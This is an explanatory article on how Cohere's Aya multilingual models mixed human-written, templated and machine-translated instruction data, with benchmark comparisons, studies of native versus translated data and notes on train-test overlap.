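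The developers had 203 million pairs to draw on but trained on only 25 million examples, so they had to decide how much of the training each source would supply. *Aya Model* compares three versions:

| Source | Pairs available | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 199,500 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Aya Collection, templated | 18.9 million | 4% | 10% | 1.5% |
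| Aya Collection, translated | 7.5 million | 30% | 20% | 47.5% |
| xP3x | 168 million | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Data Provenance Collection | 1.65 million | 6% | 10% | 3.5% |
| ShareGPT-Command | 6.8 million | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |

The last three sources come from outside the Collection. xP3x extends xP3 to more languages. Reviewers inspected all its templates and removed half of the English ones and 36% of the others, for faults such as very short answers and near-duplicate wording. The Data Provenance Collection consists of datasets with permissive licences, almost all in high-resource languages. For ShareGPT-Command, the developers took prompts from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and had Cohere's Command model answer them in English. They then translated the results into 93 languages with NLLB.

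Cohere For AI released the translation-heavy version as Aya 101. Translations made up 70% of its training examples, templated data 20% and human-written pairs 10%. About 59% of the examples came from the Collection, counting the Aya Dataset as part of it. The names of the other versions are relative, because even the human-heavy version had more translated than human-written examples.

### What changing the mixture did

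The baseline in these experiments was mT0x, which is mT5 fine-tuned on xP3x alone, without the reviewers' pruning. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | mT0x | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-answer tasks absent from training | 65.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Translation into English | 20.2 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Translation from English | 14.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
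| News summaries | 21.4 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 76.1 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

On the fixed-answer tasks, all three versions beat mT0x by at least eight points and differed from each other by only about one point. The variety of sources seems to have mattered much more than their exact proportions. When the developers added sources one at a time, most of the gain on the fixed-answer tasks came with the Collection's templates and the pruning of xP3x, while most of the gain in translation came with the translated data.

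In the scores above, the human-heavy version matched or slightly beat the translation-heavy one on everything except translation. This gives little support to the description in *Aya Model* of the human-heavy version as generally the weakest. *Aya Model* suggests that this version was trained on the same pairs too often, but the scores give little support to that either. The human-heavy version was trained on each human-written pair about 31 times, while the template-heavy version was trained on each one about 25 times and had the best scores on three of the five tests.

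For free-form writing, however, GPT-4 preferred the translation-heavy version's answer 47% of the time and the template-heavy version's 31% of the time. The test used 1,250 prompts in five languages, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Translated test prompts can't explain it either, because volunteers wrote the prompts. The translation-heavy version did better despite being trained on half as much of the volunteers' writing as the template-heavy version.

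But this doesn't show that translation itself helps. The developers attribute the result to the material they chose to translate, which included more open-ended requests. Completions in ShareGPT-Command averaged 1,080 characters, compared with 209 in the Collection's templated data, and model judges tend to score long answers higher. The share of English also fell from 19.9% to 8.1%. To isolate the effect of translation, the developers would have needed similar requests and answers written by speakers of each language, and such data did not exist at this scale.

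### Win rates, and overlap between training and tests

Aya 101 beat the earlier multilingual models on the Dolly test prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 86% to 89% of comparisons against mT0, the version of mT5 tuned on the original xP3, and mT0x. Human annotators preferred it in 75% to 80%. These figures are averages, which differ between sections of *Aya Model*. The earlier models were weak baselines for this kind of test because they were trained largely on tasks with short answers. mT0's responses averaged 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya 101.

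The annotators also found repetition, factual errors, odd word choices and grammar mistakes in Aya 101's answers. The grammar mistakes were especially common in Russian and Serbian. The developers suspected that translation errors in the training data were a major cause, because NLLB repeats the same mistakes within a language. They did not test this, for example by checking whether the errors in the answers matched those in the data.

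Aya 101's developers kept the 200 Dolly test prompts and the human-written test set out of its training data. They also removed training datasets that might overlap with their fixed-answer tests. Bactrian-X had trained on all of Dolly, so they compared the two models on the human-written prompts instead. GPT-4 preferred Bactrian-X in English, with a win rate of 60%, but Aya 101's win rate averaged 82% across the other four languages.

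Holding out the test prompts kept Aya 101 from memorising them, but some of its advantage probably still comes from familiarity with their style. It had trained on the rest of Dolly, translated by the same NLLB model, and its developers gave Dolly extra weight. It had also trained on many other pairs by the volunteers who wrote the human-written test. Likewise, xP3x contains training examples for the summary and passage-question tests, though the developers tested on separate examples. They left mT0 out of those comparisons because the original xP3 included the test examples themselves.

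*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examines 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and singles out the later Aya models for openness about multilingual testing. It also finds that even the most open developers rarely report checking their training sets for multilingual test data.

### Native and translated data compared directly

In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison of native and translated data, which the Aya 101 experiments lacked. Their native data were the 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese pairs in the Aya Dataset. For translated data, they sampled the same number of pairs from the dataset's English part and translated them with Google Translate or Cohere's Command R. They then tuned eight base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one language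 and one type of data at a time.

These are the results for one of the models, Qwen1.5-7B. The maximum is 250 for open-ended questions and 100 for the other tests.

| Test | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by Russian speakers (TyDi QA) | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| Chinese exams (CMMLU) | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (XQuAD) | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
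| Translated maths problems | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| Machine-translated MMLU | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Translated open-ended questions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

Training on native data usually gave better results than training on translated data on tests that speakers had created in their own language and on tests where the model had to write an answer. The two kinds of data showed no consistent difference on the translated maths and exam questions, so a developer who used only those two tests would conclude that translated data was just as good.

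Native data had a large advantage on open-ended questions when people had translated the questions from English and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. It had little or no advantage when the questions were originally written in the three languages or when Command R+ was the judge. A bias of translated tests towards translated training data can't easily explain this, because it would have produced the opposite pattern.

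To find out why native data did better, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese pairs into English and back, which kept their content but added two rounds of translation errors. Models tuned on the resulting pairs beat models tuned on pairs translated from English in all ten comparisons on the Chinese exams, but in only six of ten on the Russian questions. The researchers conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation errors.

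That is plausible, but the English pairs may have been worse for other reasons. They came from different volunteers, so the comparison also reflects how well each group wrote. The translated sets may include some of the text continuations that one contributor submitted by mistake.

The learning rate also mattered. The researchers repeated the experiment with a rate 100 times lower, so each example changed the model far less. At this rate, the gap on XQuAD, which they describe as persistent, almost disappeared. Qwen1.5-7B scored 30.7 with native data and about 30 with either translation. Of the four models with published scores at both rates, three did better with translated data at the lower rate than at the normal one. So on this test, training on translated pairs at the normal rate may have damaged abilities that the base model already had.

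### What Cohere kept and replaced

Cohere's later models relied less and less on translated answers, though their developers continued to translate prompts. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these models, which Cohere For AI released in May 2024 in two sizes, 8 and 35 billion parameters. The developers cut the number of languages to 23 to match the training text of Cohere's Command models, which they used as the base.

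Aya 23's training mixture included much of the Collection. The developers filtered the Aya Dataset to 55,000 pairs in the model's 23 languages and kept 1.1 million of the Collection's NLLB translations. They also used the Collection's templates, xP3x and the Data Provenance Collection. The main change was in the conversational data. Aya 101 had used answers to the Dolly and ShareGPT prompts that NLLB translated from English, whereas for Aya 23, Command R+ answered the translated prompts directly in each language, which produced 1.63 million pairs.

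GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 to Aya 101 in 82.4% of comparisons on the Dolly prompts. Aryabumi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the stronger base model. They are probably right, since maths scores rose from 8.1% to 36.6%, but the number of languages and the source of the answers had also changed. Human annotators saw a smaller improvement, preferring Aya 23 in 50.8% of comparisons and Aya 101 in 35.6%. In English, the annotators were almost evenly split, 43% to 44%, while GPT-4 chose Aya 23 82% of the time. The annotators judged an earlier, unfinished version of the model, but a gap this large is still a reason for caution about win rates based only on GPT-4's judgments.

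Aya Expanse followed in October 2024 with the same 23 languages. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aya Expanse* that several "teacher" models, each trained for a group of languages, answered every prompt. A reward model then scored the quality of the answers, and the best one was used for training. This step improved the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B by 9.1% compared with Aya 23.

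The developers next used preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better answer in each pair. They built on earlier Cohere research in which the better answers came from a strong multilingual model and the worse ones were translations from English. For Aya Expanse, the first round of preference training used the teachers' highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

It is unclear how much of the Aya Collection remained in Aya Expanse's training data. Dang and colleagues describe the training methods in detail but not the mixture of datasets, and *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a comparison of speech translation systems, notes that the size of the training data is not public. The developers still used the Evaluation Suite, reporting win rates on its Dolly prompts.

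By 2025, Cohere's researchers were also trying to improve the prompts. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated up to 10,000 real users' English prompts into each of 12 European languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the translations in three ways. One removed unnatural phrasing, another replaced foreign references with local ones, and the third made the task harder. For example, a German prompt about Thanksgiving might first use the German word for a harvest festival and then become a prompt about Christmas in Germany. Gemma also answered all the prompts, and the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set.

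| Training prompts | Global MMLU | Maths | Win rate against translation only (mArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5 | 56.2 | – |
| More natural phrasing | 53.1 | 56.5 | 57.7% |
| Local references | 57.9 | 66.0 | 65.7% |
| Harder tasks | 54.5 | 65.1 | 61.8% |
| Half local, half harder | 57.2 | 67.3 | 67.7% |

Better phrasing alone improved free-form answers but barely affected the exam and maths scores. Changing the content helped much more, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of their results. But local references also raised the maths score by almost ten points. Cultural knowledge shouldn't help with arithmetic, so the rewriting must have improved the prompts in some other way too. Mora and colleagues had no human-written training data for comparison, and their free-form tests in languages other than English used translated prompts.

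Tiny Aya combined these methods in 2026. It has only 3.35 billion parameters but covers 70 languages, including many that Aya 23 and Aya Expanse left out. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) still call translation the starting point for extending data to more languages. They tested two newer systems, Command A Translate and DeepSeek-V3, and chose the better one for each language instead of using NLLB throughout.

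If an English prompt and its answer were good, the developers translated both. Otherwise they translated only the prompt, and in some cases rewrote it with the techniques from *The Art of Asking*. Three models then answered it in the target language, and Command A combined the best parts of their answers. The developers describe their source data only as a collection of internal and external datasets, so the role of the original Aya Collection is again uncertain.

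Salamanca and colleagues report that Tiny Aya narrowed the gaps between languages and beat the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B at translation into 46 of 55 languages. However, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found Tiny Aya strongly skewed towards the highest-resource languages. Some of that skew is expected, because the tests include languages outside Tiny Aya's 70, such as Abkhaz and Bhojpuri.

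### Languages with no alternative

The comparisons with native data leave out the languages where translation is most useful, those with few or no human-written pairs. Chen and colleagues could test Spanish and Chinese because volunteers had written thousands of pairs in each, but volunteers had written only 79 in Kurdish. Aya 101's mixture had human-written pairs in 64 languages and translated pairs in 93, so at least 29 languages had translated pairs but none from the Aya Dataset. On average, there were about 80,000 translated pairs per language.

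The other large sources had too small a share of low-resource languages to fill the gap. These languages made up 50.9% of the translated pairs from the Collection, but only 13.6% of xP3x and even less of the Collection's templated data. mT0x, trained on an extension of xP3 to 101 languages, averaged seven points lower on the fixed-answer tasks than mT0, which covered 46. The developers attribute the drop to the narrow range of datasets that supplied most of the added languages. Aya 101, trained on the full mixture, covered the same 101 languages as mT0x and scored slightly higher than mT0.

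Low-resource languages gained the most on the translation test, where Aya 101 scored 47% higher than mT0x, compared with 36% higher for high-resource languages. A model tuned on a translation system's output would be expected to improve at translation, and this gain is weak evidence of how well it converses. The GPT-4 comparisons on Dolly covered ten languages, of which only Telugu was low-resource.

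A safety experiment gives some evidence beyond translation. The developers took harmful requests, most of them machine-translated, and had an early version of Aya write refusals in each language. They gave these examples a 3% weight in the training mixture. The share of Scottish Gaelic responses that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 71% to about 10%, while scores on the general tests dropped by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The developers taught the model a useful behaviour in Gaelic without any Gaelic-speaking writers, though refusing a request is much simpler than answering one well.

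For languages like these, the realistic alternative to training on flawed translations was often a model that couldn't follow instructions in the language at all. mT0 answered some Hindi and Arabic prompts in English, and mT0x answered some Serbian ones in Bulgarian or Russian. Better translators and rewriting have since improved the options for many languages, but both need a model that already knows the language reasonably well. For this reason, Mora and colleagues did not try their method on very low-resource languages. Tiny Aya covers 70 languages, but not Kurdish, Sindhi or Somali, which are all in the Aya Collection.
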